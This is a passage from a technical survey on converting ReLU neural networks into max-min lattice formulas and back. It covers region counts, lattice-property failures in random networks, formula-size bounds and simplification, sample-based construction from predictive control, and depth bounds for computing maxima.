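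The theorem is more useful for proofs than for converting networks in practice. In their experiments, Anderson and colleagues train min-max formulas directly rather than using the theorem to convert networks, and they name more efficient representations of arbitrary ReLU networks as future work. Angulo writes out a single ReLU unit as max{g, 0} but relies on Ovchinnikov's theorem for the output of the whole network.

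### Experiments on random networks

The best evidence about how the region procedure behaves comes from a workshop paper that Preto and Finger presented in 2024 and published in 2025. They generated 1,100 random networks with up to ten inputs and up to ten hidden layers, with as many units in each hidden layer as inputs. They ran NN2PWL on every network and counted the regions and the ordered pairs of regions that violated the lattice property.

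The region counts stayed far below the number of possible patterns. The largest was 1,852, for a network with five hidden layers of ten units, which has about 10^15 possible patterns. Networks with the same 50 units in ten layers of five had at most 228 regions. Preto and Finger conclude that the number of regions grows faster with width than with depth. However, their wider networks also had more inputs, which alone allow more regions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of width from that of inputs.

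One network out of 1,100 violated the lattice property. It had 91 regions and five hidden layers of five units each, and 36 of its 8,190 ordered pairs of regions failed.

In their 2026 paper, Preto and Finger tested 700 more networks, all with five hidden layers and with one to seven units per layer. Three failed, all among the 100 networks with seven units per layer. One had 638 regions and 126 failing pairs, another had 156 regions and 387 failing pairs, and the third had 50 regions and 14 failing pairs. The workshop experiments included another 100 networks with five hidden layers of seven to ten units, and none of those failed. Three failures across these two groups of 100 are too few to establish that failures become more common as networks get wider, but enough that a converter should not skip the check.

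The choice of random weights also matters. Preto and Finger drew each weight and bias as an integer from {−1, 0, 1} plus a fraction between 0 and 1, equivalent to a uniform choice between −1 and 2. Two thirds of the weights are therefore positive, and the average is one half. In a layer of ten units, typical values grow about fivefold from one layer to the next. After several layers, the value reaching the output unit is probably far outside the range from 0 to 1 for most inputs, so clipping makes the output constant for those inputs. A function that is constant on the whole box automatically has the lattice property, and the reported counts do not separate constant functions from nonconstant ones.

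In the 2026 comparison, the roughly R² above-tests appear to account for most of the region-based method's running time. The network with 1,852 regions would need about 3.4 million of them.

### Trained networks

None of these 1,800 networks had been trained. Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, and it could make failures of the lattice property either more or less common. The networks in the experiments also had at most ten inputs, whereas even the small MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels.

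Existing work on trained networks mostly deals with the linear regions and does not construct the max-min formula. Barua and colleagues describe two earlier tools, OpenBox and TropEx, that extract a network's linear pieces, but they consider straightforward extraction impractical for all but very small networks. Their own method computes the affine function only for the inputs of interest. Their largest network for tabular data had hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. A network of that size that takes the four measurements in the Iris flower dataset as inputs would be a reasonable first candidate for a full conversion. The conversion might still take a lot of computation, since the 16 units in the first layer alone can divide the four-dimensional input space into as many as 2,517 regions.

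For larger networks, a partial conversion is often more realistic. Restricting the inputs to a small box around a point of interest fixes the state of many units, so fewer activation patterns remain. The resulting formula is guaranteed to match the network only inside the box.

One can also restrict the network to a line segment between two inputs, where the regions are intervals. One piece is above another on an interval if it is at least as large at both ends, so the tests no longer require linear programmes. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts pieces exactly along lines in networks with 160 to 384 hidden units. It uses the bound that a line meets at most (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)…(nL + 1) pieces, where n1, …, nL are the hidden-layer widths. For three layers of 64 units, the bound is 274,625, compared with 2^192 possible activation patterns.

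### Errors to expect, and how to find them

Rounding the coefficients of the literals is fairly harmless. Chen and colleagues' bound limits the formula's error at any input to the largest error in any literal at that input. Rounding in the above-tests is more dangerous, because a tiny numerical error can remove a literal. In the first quadrant, the minimum of g2 − g1 is exactly 0. If the solver returns −0.000000001 and the program rejects g2, the term becomes g1 alone. At (0, −5), that term equals 6, but h equals 1.

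Such ties are common because neighbouring pieces are equal where their regions meet. The program should therefore accept a literal whenever the minimum is at least −τ, for some small τ > 0. Wrongly accepting a literal then lowers the formula's value by at most τ, whereas the error from wrongly rejecting one has no such limit. For small networks, exact arithmetic with fractions avoids the problem.

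Step 3 uses inequalities that include equality, so it can keep degenerate regions, which have no interior. In the network for u, the two inner units receive x2 and −x2. The inequalities for both units being off hold exactly on the line x2 = 0, so this pattern passes a simple feasibility test. On the part of that line where x1 is positive, the pattern gives the affine function −x1, which is not a piece of u because u does not equal it on any open set. The extra term is harmless here, but in general such regions add unnecessary linear programmes and can cause spurious failures of the lattice property. The linear programme can detect them by maximising the margin by which all the inequalities hold. If the maximum margin is zero, the region has no interior and the program can discard it.

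Duplicate pieces appear when several patterns give the same affine function, as with the two flat ends of the tent function. They do not change the value of the formula, but they increase the number of literals and tests. Floating-point rounding can make two copies differ in the last digits, so the comparison of coefficients needs a small tolerance. Merging two distinct pieces that are very close causes an error no larger than the gap between them.

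A missing region is worse, because if the solver wrongly reports a polyhedron as empty, the formula lacks that region's term and can be too low there. A simple check is to draw random inputs, compute their activation patterns with the network, and look for patterns missing from the list.

Comparing the formula with the network at random inputs will catch many of these mistakes, and the sign of the difference helps to locate them. If the formula's value is too high, a term is missing a literal or the lattice property does not hold. If it is too low, a region is missing or a term contains an extra literal. Random inputs rarely land in very small regions, so the comparison should also include an interior point of every region, which the margin calculation supplies. Agreement at all these points does not prove that the formula is correct, because a term can still be too large elsewhere in a region.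 The direct test, which solves one linear programme per term and region, does prove it if the list of regions is complete.

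## The size of the formula and how to shorten it

A max-min formula can be much larger than the network it comes from. Some of that size is unavoidable, but the conversion procedures also produce literals and terms that can be removed without changing the function.

Four numbers describe the formula's size: the number of linear regions R, the number of distinct pieces N (at most R), the number of terms M, and the number of literals in each term. Because terms can share pieces, the formula may contain far more than N literals.

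### How many regions a network can have

Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane. With w units and n inputs, w hyperplanes cut the input space into at most

C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n)

regions, where C(w, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of w. For one hidden layer this is the exact maximum, a result that Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, credit to Pascanu and colleagues.

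In a deeper network, the next layer's units switch along hyperplanes inside each region of the earlier layers, and these hyperplanes cut the region into at most the number of parts given by the sum above. With L hidden layers of width w, where w is at least n, the number of regions is therefore at most that sum raised to the power L. With two inputs, a single layer of fifty units gives at most 1,276 regions, while five layers of ten units give at most 56^5, or about 551 million.

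Well-chosen weights can bring the number of regions fairly close to this bound. If w is a multiple of n, each layer can fold every input coordinate into w/n stretches, which gives at least (w/n)^(nL) regions. The upper bound is at most (ew/n)^(nL), where e is about 2.718. The maximum grows exponentially with depth and with the number of inputs, but only polynomially with width. Chen, Garudadri and Rao list several refinements of the upper bound, by Montúfar, Serra, Hinz and others. Typical networks can have far fewer regions. For ten inputs and five layers of ten units, the bound is 2^50, whereas the largest count in Preto and Finger's random networks was 1,852.

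### Every piece must be a literal

If f equals the piece p on a nonempty open set U, then p must be a literal in every max-min formula for f. At each point of U, the formula has the value of one of its literals, so some literal equals p there. A literal different from p can equal it only on a hyperplane, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot cover U. The same argument works for min-max forms and for any other nesting of maxima and minima.

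A formula therefore has at least N different literals, however cleverly one simplifies it. The tent map shows how large N can be:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

T rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying T to its own output gives two peaks and four pieces: 4x, 2 − 4x, 4x − 2 and 4 − 4x. Each further application turns every rise or fall into a rise followed by a fall, which doubles the number of pieces. The function T^L, which applies T L times, therefore has 2^L different pieces. Each application uses two hidden units, because the affine output of one copy merges with the input weights of the next. A network with 40 hidden units can therefore compute T^20, and any max-min formula for T^20 needs at least 1,048,576 literals.

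T^20 does have a formula of exactly that size, with one term for each peak. For two applications, it is

T^2(x) = max{min{4x, 2 − 4x}, min{4x − 2, 4 − 4x}}.

A formula needs at least as many terms as f has peaks. Each term is concave and never exceeds f. If one term reached 1 at two peaks, it would be at least 1 everywhere between them, but f drops to 0 there. So T^20 needs at least 524,288 terms, and any conversion algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case just to write the formula down. Unlike the argument from the hardness of verification, this one does not rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

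The number of terms can also be much larger than the number of pieces. The function T^10(x1) + T^10(x2) again takes 40 hidden units, four in each of ten layers. It divides the unit square into 1,024 × 1,024 regions, but many of these share an affine function, so there are only 4,092 distinct pieces. For example, (1024x1 − 2) + 1024x2 and 1024x1 + (1024x2 − 2) are the same piece. But the function has 512 × 512 = 262,144 separate peaks of height 2, and each needs its own term.

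| Function | Hidden units | R | N | Smallest M | Literals per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tent with flat ends, max{0, min{x, 2 − x}} | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| T^20(x) on [0, 1] | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 2 |
| T^10(x1) + T^10(x2) on the unit square | 40 | 1,048,576 | 4,092 | 262,144 | 4 |

### How many terms N pieces can need

The proof of Ovchinnikov's theorem gives one term for each cell in which the order of the pieces is fixed. N pieces form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes at most one cutting hyperplane. The number of cells is therefore at most

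C(N(N − 1)/2, 0) + C(N(N − 1)/2, 1) + … + C(N(N − 1)/2, n).

The number of cells is also at most N!, because different cells have different orders. Chen, Garudadri and Rao use the smaller of N! and the sum, and they note that the sum is at most N^(2n), which is polynomial in N if the number of inputs is fixed. For h, the sum is 22 and N! is 24, but there are only eight cells, and two terms suffice.

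A third bound depends only on the number of pieces, N. If we drop every group of literals that contains another group, as in the cell-by-cell formula for h, at most C(N, ⌊N/2⌋) groups remain, by Sperner's theorem. For example, ten pieces need at most 252 terms.

One might expect M to be at most R as well, with one term for each region. Chen, Garudadri and Rao assume this, following the 1999 theorem of Tarela and Martinez, and they take R to be the smallest possible number of convex regions. But the region-by-region construction can fail even for the smallest division. Consider

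v(x1, x2) = min{max{0, x2}, 1 + |x1| − x2}.

This function is 0 on the half-plane x2 ≤ 0, which is a single region in the smallest division. As with u, every other piece is negative somewhere on that half-plane, so the formula can never be negative, but v(0, 5) = min{5, −4} = −4. The bound M ≤ R still holds for v, which has five convex regions and a correct formula with four terms. However, the construction behind that bound fails for v, so the number of fixed-order cells is the safer bound.

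### The cost of swapping forms

The distributive law turns a max-min formula with M terms of K literals each into a min-max formula with K^M terms.

Most of them are usually unnecessary. T^5 has 32 pieces and 16 max-min terms with two literals each, so distribution gives 2^16 = 65,536 min-max terms. The fixed-order cells give far fewer. Thirty-two lines cross in at most 496 points, which divide the interval into at most 497 cells, and each cell gives at most one term. The shortest min-max form has only 17, one for each of the 15 valleys between peaks and one for each end of the interval. For T^2 the corresponding formula is

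T^2(x) = min{4x, max{2 − 4x, 4x − 2}, 4 − 4x}.

It is therefore better to build the second form from the cells than to distribute the first, at least when the network has few inputs. With many inputs, the second form can be exponentially long whichever method one uses. Take

max{min{x1, x2}, min{x3, x4}, …, min{x(2M−1), x(2M)}},

which has M terms and 2M inputs. Its value is 0 at each of the 2^M points where one coordinate in every pair is 0 and the other is 1. Halfway between any two of these points, its value is 1/2. A min-max term is convex and never lies below the function, so it cannot be 0 at two of these points. The min-max form therefore needs at least 2^M terms.

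### Removing literals and terms

For T^20, the region procedure produces the 524,288 terms with 524,289 literals in each, about 275 billion literals in total. Only two literals per term are needed.

The simplest reductions need no geometry. The first deletes repeated terms. The second then applies the absorption rule, max{a, min{a, b}} = a, to remove any term whose group contains another term's group. The same rule in Boolean logic is A or (A and B) = A.

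The analogy with logic becomes exact if we choose a number s and let the variable Ai be true when the literal li is at least s. Then f(x) ≥ s exactly when the formula is true with "and" in place of min and "or" in place of max. Since the formula contains no "not", absorption alone would give a unique shortest form if the variables could take all combinations of values. But the values of the affine functions are not independent, so some combinations never occur. Circuit designers call such combinations "don't cares" and use them to shorten circuits further. Finding these extra reductions for max-min formulas requires linear programmes.

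Removing a literal can only raise its term. The literal is redundant if the shortened term still never exceeds f. One can check this on each linear region with the direct test from the conversion procedure. If the min-max form is available, one can instead compare the shortened term S with each min-max term V, by maximising t over x and s subject to

lk(x) ≥ s + t for every literal lk in S, and lm(x) ≤ s for every literal lm in V.

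A positive t means that the shortened term is too large at x. If no V gives a positive t, one can drop the literal. When S and V share a literal, t cannot be positive, so the linear programme is unnecessary.

In the formula for h, g2 cannot be dropped from min{g1, g2}. Dropping it would leave g1, which passes the comparison with max{g1, g3} because g1 appears in both, but fails the comparison with max{g2, g4} at (0, −5). This is the same point where wrongly rejecting g2 made the formula incorrect earlier.

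Removing a term can only lower the formula's value. A term is redundant if some other term equals f at every point where the first does. Checking one interior point of each fixed-order cell is enough to establish this.

After each deletion, the tests have to start again from the new formula. Two identical terms are each redundant while the other is present, but deleting both can change the function. The same can happen with two literals in one term. When no term or literal can be deleted without changing the function, the formula is irredundant. It is not necessarily the shortest, because a different order of deletions may lead to a smaller formula.

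Control engineers developed much of this work to save memory. One method removed redundant parameters from the formula, and Xu, van den Boom and colleagues (2016) later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for an irredundant form, with algorithms to find it. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control with application* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history.

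Xu, Xu and colleagues illustrate the process with a function of one variable that has four pieces. The following choice of pieces reproduces their table of terms:

l1 = x, l2 = 8 − x, l3 = x − 6, l4 = 2.

The function rises along l1 until x = 4, falls along l2 until x = 7, rises along l3 until x = 8, and then stays at the constant l4.

| Interval | Function equals | Pieces at least as large |
|---|---|---|
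| x < 2 | l1 | l1, l2, l4 |
| 2 < x < 4 | l1 | l1, l2 |
| 4 < x < 6 | l2 | l1, l2 |
| 6 < x < 7 | l2 | l1, l2, l4 |
| 7 < x < 8 | l3 | l1, l3, l4 |
| x > 8 | l4 | l1, l3, l4 |

Deleting repeats leaves three of the six terms. The group {l1, l2, l4} contains {l1, l2}, so absorption removes it. The result is

max{min{l1, l2}, min{l1, l3, l4}}.

Xu, Xu and colleagues call this formula irredundant, but l1 is unnecessary in the second term. Up to x = 7, l3 is never above the function, so min{l3, l4} isn't either. Beyond x = 7, min{l3, l4} equals the function. Removing l1 from the second term therefore leaves the function unchanged and gives max{min{l1, l2}, min{l3, l4}}. Absorption cannot justify this step because it depends on where the lines lie. The new formula contains each piece exactly once, so it cannot have fewer literals.

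### Building the formula from samples

When there are too many regions to list, one can build an approximate formula from a sample of inputs. Engineers do this for model predictive control, in which a controller computes actions for several steps ahead, applies the first one and then recomputes from the new state. For a linear system with linear constraints and a quadratic objective, the best action is a piecewise-linear function of the state. Engineers can compute its regions and pieces in advance and store them in a table, but the number of possible regions grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

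Xu, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression*, solve the planning problem only at sampled states. The solution at a state xi shows which constraints hold with equality, and these determine the affine function ui that gives the best action throughout the surrounding region. The term for xi is then the minimum of all sampled functions uj with

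uj(xi) ≥ ui(xi).

Each term of the min-max form is the maximum of the functions uj for which uj(xi) ≤ ui(xi). Each inequality compares two values at a single sample point xi, so checking it needs no linear programme. If two functions are equal at a sample point, the point is moved slightly so that it lies inside a cell where the order of the functions is fixed.

The method should carry over to trained ReLU networks, since the activation pattern at an input also determines the piece there.

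If the samples miss a piece, the term for one sample may be too large at another. The proof of Ovchinnikov's theorem shows that adding some piece from the segment between the two samples would correct the term. Xu, Lou and colleagues therefore keep halving the segment and adding samples until no term is too large at another sample. The formula then equals the control function on the whole fixed-order cell around each sample.

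If the samples include every piece, comparing the two forms bounds their error away from the sample points. Each sampled term then also appears in the full cell-by-cell formula, so the sampled max-min form is never above the true function and the sampled min-max form is never below it. The error of either form is therefore at most the largest gap between them, and if they agree everywhere, both are exact.

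For h, take the four samples (2, 1), (−2, 1), (−1, −2) and (1, −2), one in each quadrant. After absorption, the max-min version is the usual formula for h. The min-max version is

min{max{g1, g3, g4}, max{g1, g2, g3}, max{g2, g4}}.

At (1, 2), the first version gives 0 and the second gives 1. Taking (1, 2) as a fifth sample adds the term max{g1, g3}, and the two versions then agree everywhere.

The condition that every piece has been found is essential. If all the samples for h came from the first quadrant, both versions would be g1, so they would agree everywhere but be wrong in the other three quadrants. Xu, Lou and colleagues use linear programmes to check that no max-min term exceeds any min-max term anywhere in the domain, which is necessary for the list of pieces to be complete. A violation means that a piece is missing and shows where to look for it. An incomplete list can also pass,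 as it would with the first-quadrant samples, but the researchers report that the list was complete in most of their experiments.

They also tested whether the two versions agree instead of proving it. In each of their larger examples, the two agreed at all five million random test points. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they conclude with 99.99% confidence that the versions agree on more than 99.9% of the domain. Because the test found no disagreements, a direct calculation gives a stronger result at the same confidence, that the versions differ on less than two millionths of the domain. They also computed the optimal action at every test point, and both versions matched it. "Error-free" in the title is thus a statistical claim for these examples.

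| Example | State variables | Samples | Stored numbers | Preparation | Time per action | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 4,096 | 143 | 41 s | 0.00009 s | 0.0052 s with a region table |
| Ten-variable system, planning 10 steps | 10 | 7,808 | 320 | 85 s | 0.00017 s | 0.0077 s solving each plan afresh |
| The same system, planning 20 steps | 10 | 10,188 | 418 | 229 s | 0.00027 s | 0.015 s solving each plan afresh |

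The sizes and times per action in the table are for the max-min version. The pendulum formula has 13 pieces and six terms. Its 143 stored numbers are 65 coefficients and up to 78 indices recording which pieces belong to which term. Xu, Lou and colleagues compare this with 104,535 numbers for the region table, but that overstates the saving because the region table covers all 2,271 regions of the full solution, while the formula covers a smaller box of states. In a somewhat larger box, they found 47 pieces instead of 13.

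The ten-variable example is more impressive because the standard toolbox ran out of memory before it could produce a table. A grid of samples in ten dimensions would have been too large, so Xu, Lou and colleagues sampled along 300 simulated trajectories. They found 16 pieces and formulas with nine and eight terms. An earlier specialised method had solved the ten-step version in 73 seconds, but it produced a list of regions that still had to be searched at every step.

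Xu, Xu and colleagues used the max-min version to control a simulated satellite with seven state variables. It computed each action in 0.00014 seconds, compared with 0.006 seconds for solving the planning problem each time, and used the same amount of thrust. Its behaviour differed slightly from the optimal controller's. A simpler linear controller took only 0.000005 seconds per action, but it used about 40% more thrust and exceeded the speed limit of the satellite's flywheel.

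### Searching over possible formulas

In predictive control, each sample gives a whole affine function. Chen, Klivans and Meka study a harder problem, in which a learning algorithm is given only the values of an unknown piecewise-linear function at random inputs. Their algorithm searches for the few directions in input space that affect the function and tests candidate functions on those directions. For general piecewise-linear functions, the candidates are max-min formulas, so the number of possible formulas limits how fast the search can be.

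N affine functions give 2^N possible groups of literals and 2^(2^N) sets of groups. Absorption makes many of these sets equivalent, so four literals give 65,536 sets but only 166 different formulas. The number of different formulas still grows doubly exponentially with N, and six literals give 7,828,352.

Chen, Klivans and Meka instead use the fact that the order of the pieces' values at a point determines which piece the formula returns, so it is enough to try every way of assigning a piece to each order. They count at most (N!)^N assignments, which they bound by N^(N²), and this factor appears in their running time. The base and exponent seem to be swapped, since choosing one of N pieces for each of N! orders allows N^(N!) assignments. Their main theorem, on ReLU networks, does not depend on this count because its algorithm searches over weight matrices instead of formulas.

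## Building a network from a max-min formula

Converting a max-min formula into a network is easier than the reverse. ReLU units can compute the maximum or minimum of two numbers exactly, and a max-min formula contains no other nonlinear operation. The new network is usually much larger than the one the formula came from, so most of the research is about how few units and layers are needed.

### Maxima and minima from ReLU units

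The larger of two numbers a and b is b plus the amount, if any, by which a exceeds it:

max{a, b} = b + ReLU(a − b).

A ReLU can compute the maximum of two numbers through max{a, b} = b + ReLU(a − b), and the minimum through min{a, b} = a − ReLU(a − b). *Expression of Fractals Through Neural Network Functions* (2019) uses both identities. In a network without skip connections, the b outside the ReLU in the first identity also has to pass through the hidden layer. This takes two more units, since b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), so each maximum needs three units in total. *AReN* uses four, because it starts from max{a, b} = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2 and computes each term with two units.

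For more than two numbers, the network works like a knockout tournament. The first hidden layer compares the numbers in pairs, the next compares the winners, and so on, so k numbers take ⌈log2 k⌉ hidden layers. The only operations between rounds are sums and differences, which can be merged into the next layer's weights. If k is a power of two, the network makes k − 1 comparisons with three units each, for a total of 3(k − 1) units. Otherwise, at least one round has an odd number of entries, and carrying the unpaired number forward takes two units. Five numbers, for example, take 16 units in three layers. Chen, Garudadri and Rao prove that fewer than 6k − 3 units always suffice, compared with a bound of 8k − 4 for earlier constructions.

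The same tree computes a minimum if one negates its inputs and output, because min{a1, …, ak} = −max{−a1, …, −ak}. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) also mentions a narrower, deeper alternative to the tree, based on a recursive formula. Such a network can carry a running maximum and compare it with one new number in each layer.

### Rebuilding the example network

The formula for h, max{min{g1, g2}, min{g3, g4}}, has three comparisons and therefore needs nine units. Since g2 − g1 and g4 − g3 both equal x2, the six units of the first hidden layer give

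t1 = ReLU(1 + x1) − ReLU(−1 − x1) − ReLU(x2)

t2 = ReLU(1) − ReLU(−1) − ReLU(x2),

and the three units of the second give

h = ReLU(t2) − ReLU(−t2) + ReLU(t1 − t2).

At (2, 3), t1 is 3 − 0 − 3 = 0 and t2 is 1 − 0 − 3 = −2, so the output is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, as before.

The original network had two units in one layer. The rebuilt one has two units with constant inputs and two that are copies of each other. Since t1 − t2 = x1 and t2 = 1 − ReLU(x2), one can simplify it by hand back to the original, h = 1 − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1). A program that only follows the tree will not find this cancellation.

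Suppose a formula has M terms with K literals each, where M and K are powers of two. Any formula can be padded to this form by repeating literals or terms, which doesn't change its value. The minima take 3M(K − 1) units and the maximum takes 3(M − 1), for a total of 3(MK − 1) units in log2 K + log2 M hidden layers. For the repeated tent map T^20, which has 524,288 terms of two literals, that is 3,145,725 units in 20 hidden layers. The original network has 40 units in the same number of hidden layers.

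### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network is a ReLU network with the layout of a max-min formula. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) defines one of size (N, M) as a chain of four parts:

1. An affine layer computes N affine functions of the input.
2. M selector matrices each pick N of these functions, with repeats allowed. Every row of a selector matrix contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros.
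3. M minimum networks each take the smallest of the N values they receive.
4. One maximum network takes the largest of the M minima.

The selectors contain no ReLU, so they can merge with the neighbouring weights. (*Safe-by-Repair* (2021) ends its version of the definition with a maximum over N inputs, evidently a misprint for M.) For a function with several outputs, one places several networks of equal size side by side.

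The function h fits into size (4, 2). The first selector picks g1, g2, g2, g2 and the second picks g3, g4, g4, g4. Padding has to repeat functions in this way because an added 0 could become the minimum or maximum and change the output.

A network of size (N, M) can exactly represent any piecewise-linear function that has at most N pieces and a max-min formula of at most M terms in those pieces. An engineer who knows these bounds can therefore choose the layout before knowing the function. The rigid structure also makes these networks easier to verify than general ReLU networks, and *Fast BATLLNN* (2021) uses the structure for this purpose.

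### Choosing the size before training

Ferlez and Shoukry designed *AReN* to choose N and M for a predictive controller without first computing the controller. The set of constraints that hold with equality at the best plan determines which affine function gives the action. With ρ constraints there are at most 2^ρ such sets, and *AReN* is meant to find a smaller bound.

To find N, Ferlez and Shoukry weaken the conditions for an optimal plan until they no longer depend on the system's state, which leaves a list of linear inequalities. A logic solver proposes the largest set of constraints it has not yet excluded, and a linear programme checks whether the corresponding inequalities have a solution. If they don't, the algorithm finds a small conflicting subset and excludes later proposals that contain it. If they do, it records the set and excludes later proposals contained in that set. At the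 end it counts all subsets of the recorded sets. This count is a safe value for N because it includes every set that can occur, and usually some that can't.

The estimate for M is less well supported. *AReN* allows one term for each fixed-order cell and bounds the number of cells by C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n). The bound in the previous section has N(N − 1)/2 in place of N. Four affine functions of one variable can cross at six points and make seven cells, but *AReN*'s formula gives five. The resulting network may still be large enough, because most functions need far fewer terms than there are cells, but the proof does not establish this. Replacing N with N(N − 1)/2 repairs the proof and makes the network larger.

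If N and M are large enough, some choice of weights makes the network equal to the optimal controller, but training is not guaranteed to find them. The training data may miss whole regions, or gradient descent may settle on a worse controller that could violate the constraints. *AReN* also prescribes only the layer sizes, so unrestricted training can change the weights that perform the comparisons, and the network may then no longer be a max-min formula.

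Ferlez and Shoukry timed the calculation of N but did not report training a network. The calculation took under a minute and a half in tests with different numbers of state variables, and under an hour and a half for a system with 100 state variables and an estimate of more than 300,000 pieces. The estimates were about a tenth of 2^ρ. But for 300,000 pieces and 100 variables, *AReN*'s formula for M gives more than 10^389 terms, so nobody could build that network. The method looks practical only for systems with few state variables and few pieces. *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) applied the same architecture to nonlinear systems, again using an upper bound on the number of pieces.

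### How many units suffice

Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that ReLU networks can represent every piecewise-linear function, but they bounded only the number of layers, not the number of units. Juncai He and colleagues gave the first bound on units in 2020. It grows like 2^(NR), with further factors that depend on the number of inputs. Here R is the smallest number of convex regions. In 2021, Hertrich and colleagues gave a width of order N^(2n² + 3n + 1), which is polynomial in N but enormous when n is large.

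Chen, Garudadri and Rao got much smaller bounds by building the network from the max-min form:

| What one knows about the function | Units | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| R | order R² | at most 2⌈log2 R⌉ |
| R and N | order NR | at most ⌈log2 R⌉ + ⌈log2 N⌉ |
| N, with any number of inputs | order N · N! | order N log N |
| N, with n small compared with N | order N^(2n + 1) | order n log N |

The first three rows do not depend on the number of inputs. For a function with three pieces and ten inputs, the formula of Hertrich and colleagues gives a width of more than 10^110, and the new bound is 95 units. With five pieces, the bound of He and colleagues can reach about 2^600, compared with 3,615 units. (Chen, Garudadri and Rao print 7.92 × 10^28 for the older bound in this example, but that is its value for four pieces.)

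They also give an algorithm that constructs the network. Its inputs are the regions, given as lists of linear inequalities, and a way to evaluate the function. In each region it evaluates the function at enough points to solve for the affine piece. It then finds the literals of each term with the linear programmes described earlier and assembles the trees. The running time is polynomial in the number of regions, but if the function came from an existing network, that number may be exponential in the network's size.

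The algorithm and the proof of the bounds that involve R both use one term for each region, the construction that fails for the function v in the previous section. The algorithm is correct when the regions have the lattice property, as the fixed-order cells do. The bounds in terms of N alone still hold, because they can be proved directly from those cells. The R² bound may also hold for every function, but this proof does not establish it.

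For two inputs, Zanotti (2025) proves a much better result in *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²*. Two hidden layers and a number of units proportional to p are enough, where p is the number of connected regions. These regions may be non-convex and even have holes, so p can be smaller than R. The closest earlier result, by Koutschan and colleagues, gave a width of order N³.

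Zanotti decomposes the function without using the max-min form. Around each corner where regions meet, he extends the nearby regions outwards to infinity, which gives a simple function with a single corner. Adding these functions counts the bend along each edge between two corners twice, so for each such edge he subtracts a function that bends along the whole line through it. Affine corrections complete the identity, which reduces to Euler's formula for vertices, edges and faces when applied to the constant function 1 on a connected network of edges. Each simple function then splits into expressions of the form ±max{f1, ±max{f2, f3}}, at most 9p in total.

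Zanotti thinks it unlikely that fewer than order p parameters could represent every such function. If that is right, extra depth would help little in the worst case in two dimensions. Particular functions can still need far fewer parameters in a deep network. For example, a deep network can represent T^10(x1) + T^10(x2), which has roughly a million regions, with 40 units.

### Sums of maxima

Arora, He and Hertrich and their colleagues all started from a different formula. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every piecewise-linear function of n inputs is a sum

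f = ± max{…} ± max{…} ± … ± max{…},

in which each maximum is over at most n + 1 affine functions. A network can compute all the maxima side by side and add them in its output layer, which costs no extra depth. It therefore needs only ⌈log2(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers, however many pieces f has. A network built from the max-min form gets deeper as the formula gets longer. For T^20, which has one input, the sum of maxima needs a single hidden layer and the max-min tree needs twenty.

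The function h is already a sum of this kind, max{1, 1 + x1} − max{0, x2}, so one hidden layer is enough.

The sum has disadvantages of its own. *AReN* gives the example

|x| = max{−x, 3x + 4} − max{0, 4x + 4} + max{0, 2x}.

This is correct for every x, but the piece x does not appear in it. Unlike the literals of a max-min formula, the affine functions in a sum may be individually unrelated to the values of f. Ferlez and Shoukry chose the max-min form because N and a bound on M determine its layout. The number of maxima in Wang and Sun's construction depends in a complicated way on the particular pieces, and the simple upper bounds on it are exponential.

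### How many hidden layers are necessary

Wang and Sun's theorem implies that the depth needed to represent all piecewise-linear functions of n inputs is the depth needed for the maximum of n + 1 numbers. Hertrich and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the tree has optimal depth, meaning that some functions need ⌈log2(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers. Haase and colleagues proved this for networks with integer weights, but it is false for real weights. Bakaev and colleagues (2026) computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tree needs three, and used this to lower the general upper bound to ⌈log3(n − 1)⌉ + 1 hidden layers for n ≥ 3.

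In July 2026, Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, extended this by computer search. They combined blocks of the form

max{sum of k pairwise maxima, sum of k pairwise maxima},

where the first hidden layer computes the pairwise maxima and the second computes the outer one. Since the maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, they averaged each block over all orders and then had to check only inputs with x1 ≤ … ≤ xn. On those inputs every pairwise maximum is simply one of the coordinates. The search becomes a system of linear equations for the blocks' coefficients: all the bends must cancel, and the linear part left over must equal xn. For six numbers, four types of block suffice. For twelve, the system had over 12 million unknowns, and the solution uses 16,536 types.

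They also showed how to replace the pairwise maxima in the first layer with copies of the twelve-number network, so that each additional hidden layer multiplies the number of inputs by six.

| Hidden layers | Binary tree | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 12 numbers |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

This gives ⌈log6((n + 1)/2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers for any function of n inputs. In August, Wang and Basu published *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, which independently gives different two-layer formulas for the maximum of five to eight numbers. Their systems for nine and ten numbers were too large to solve exactly. They credit Rueß and colleagues with only ten numbers and a logarithm to base 5, evidently because they were citing an earlier version. The base is half the largest number of inputs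 that two layers can handle, so ten inputs give base 5 and twelve give base 6.

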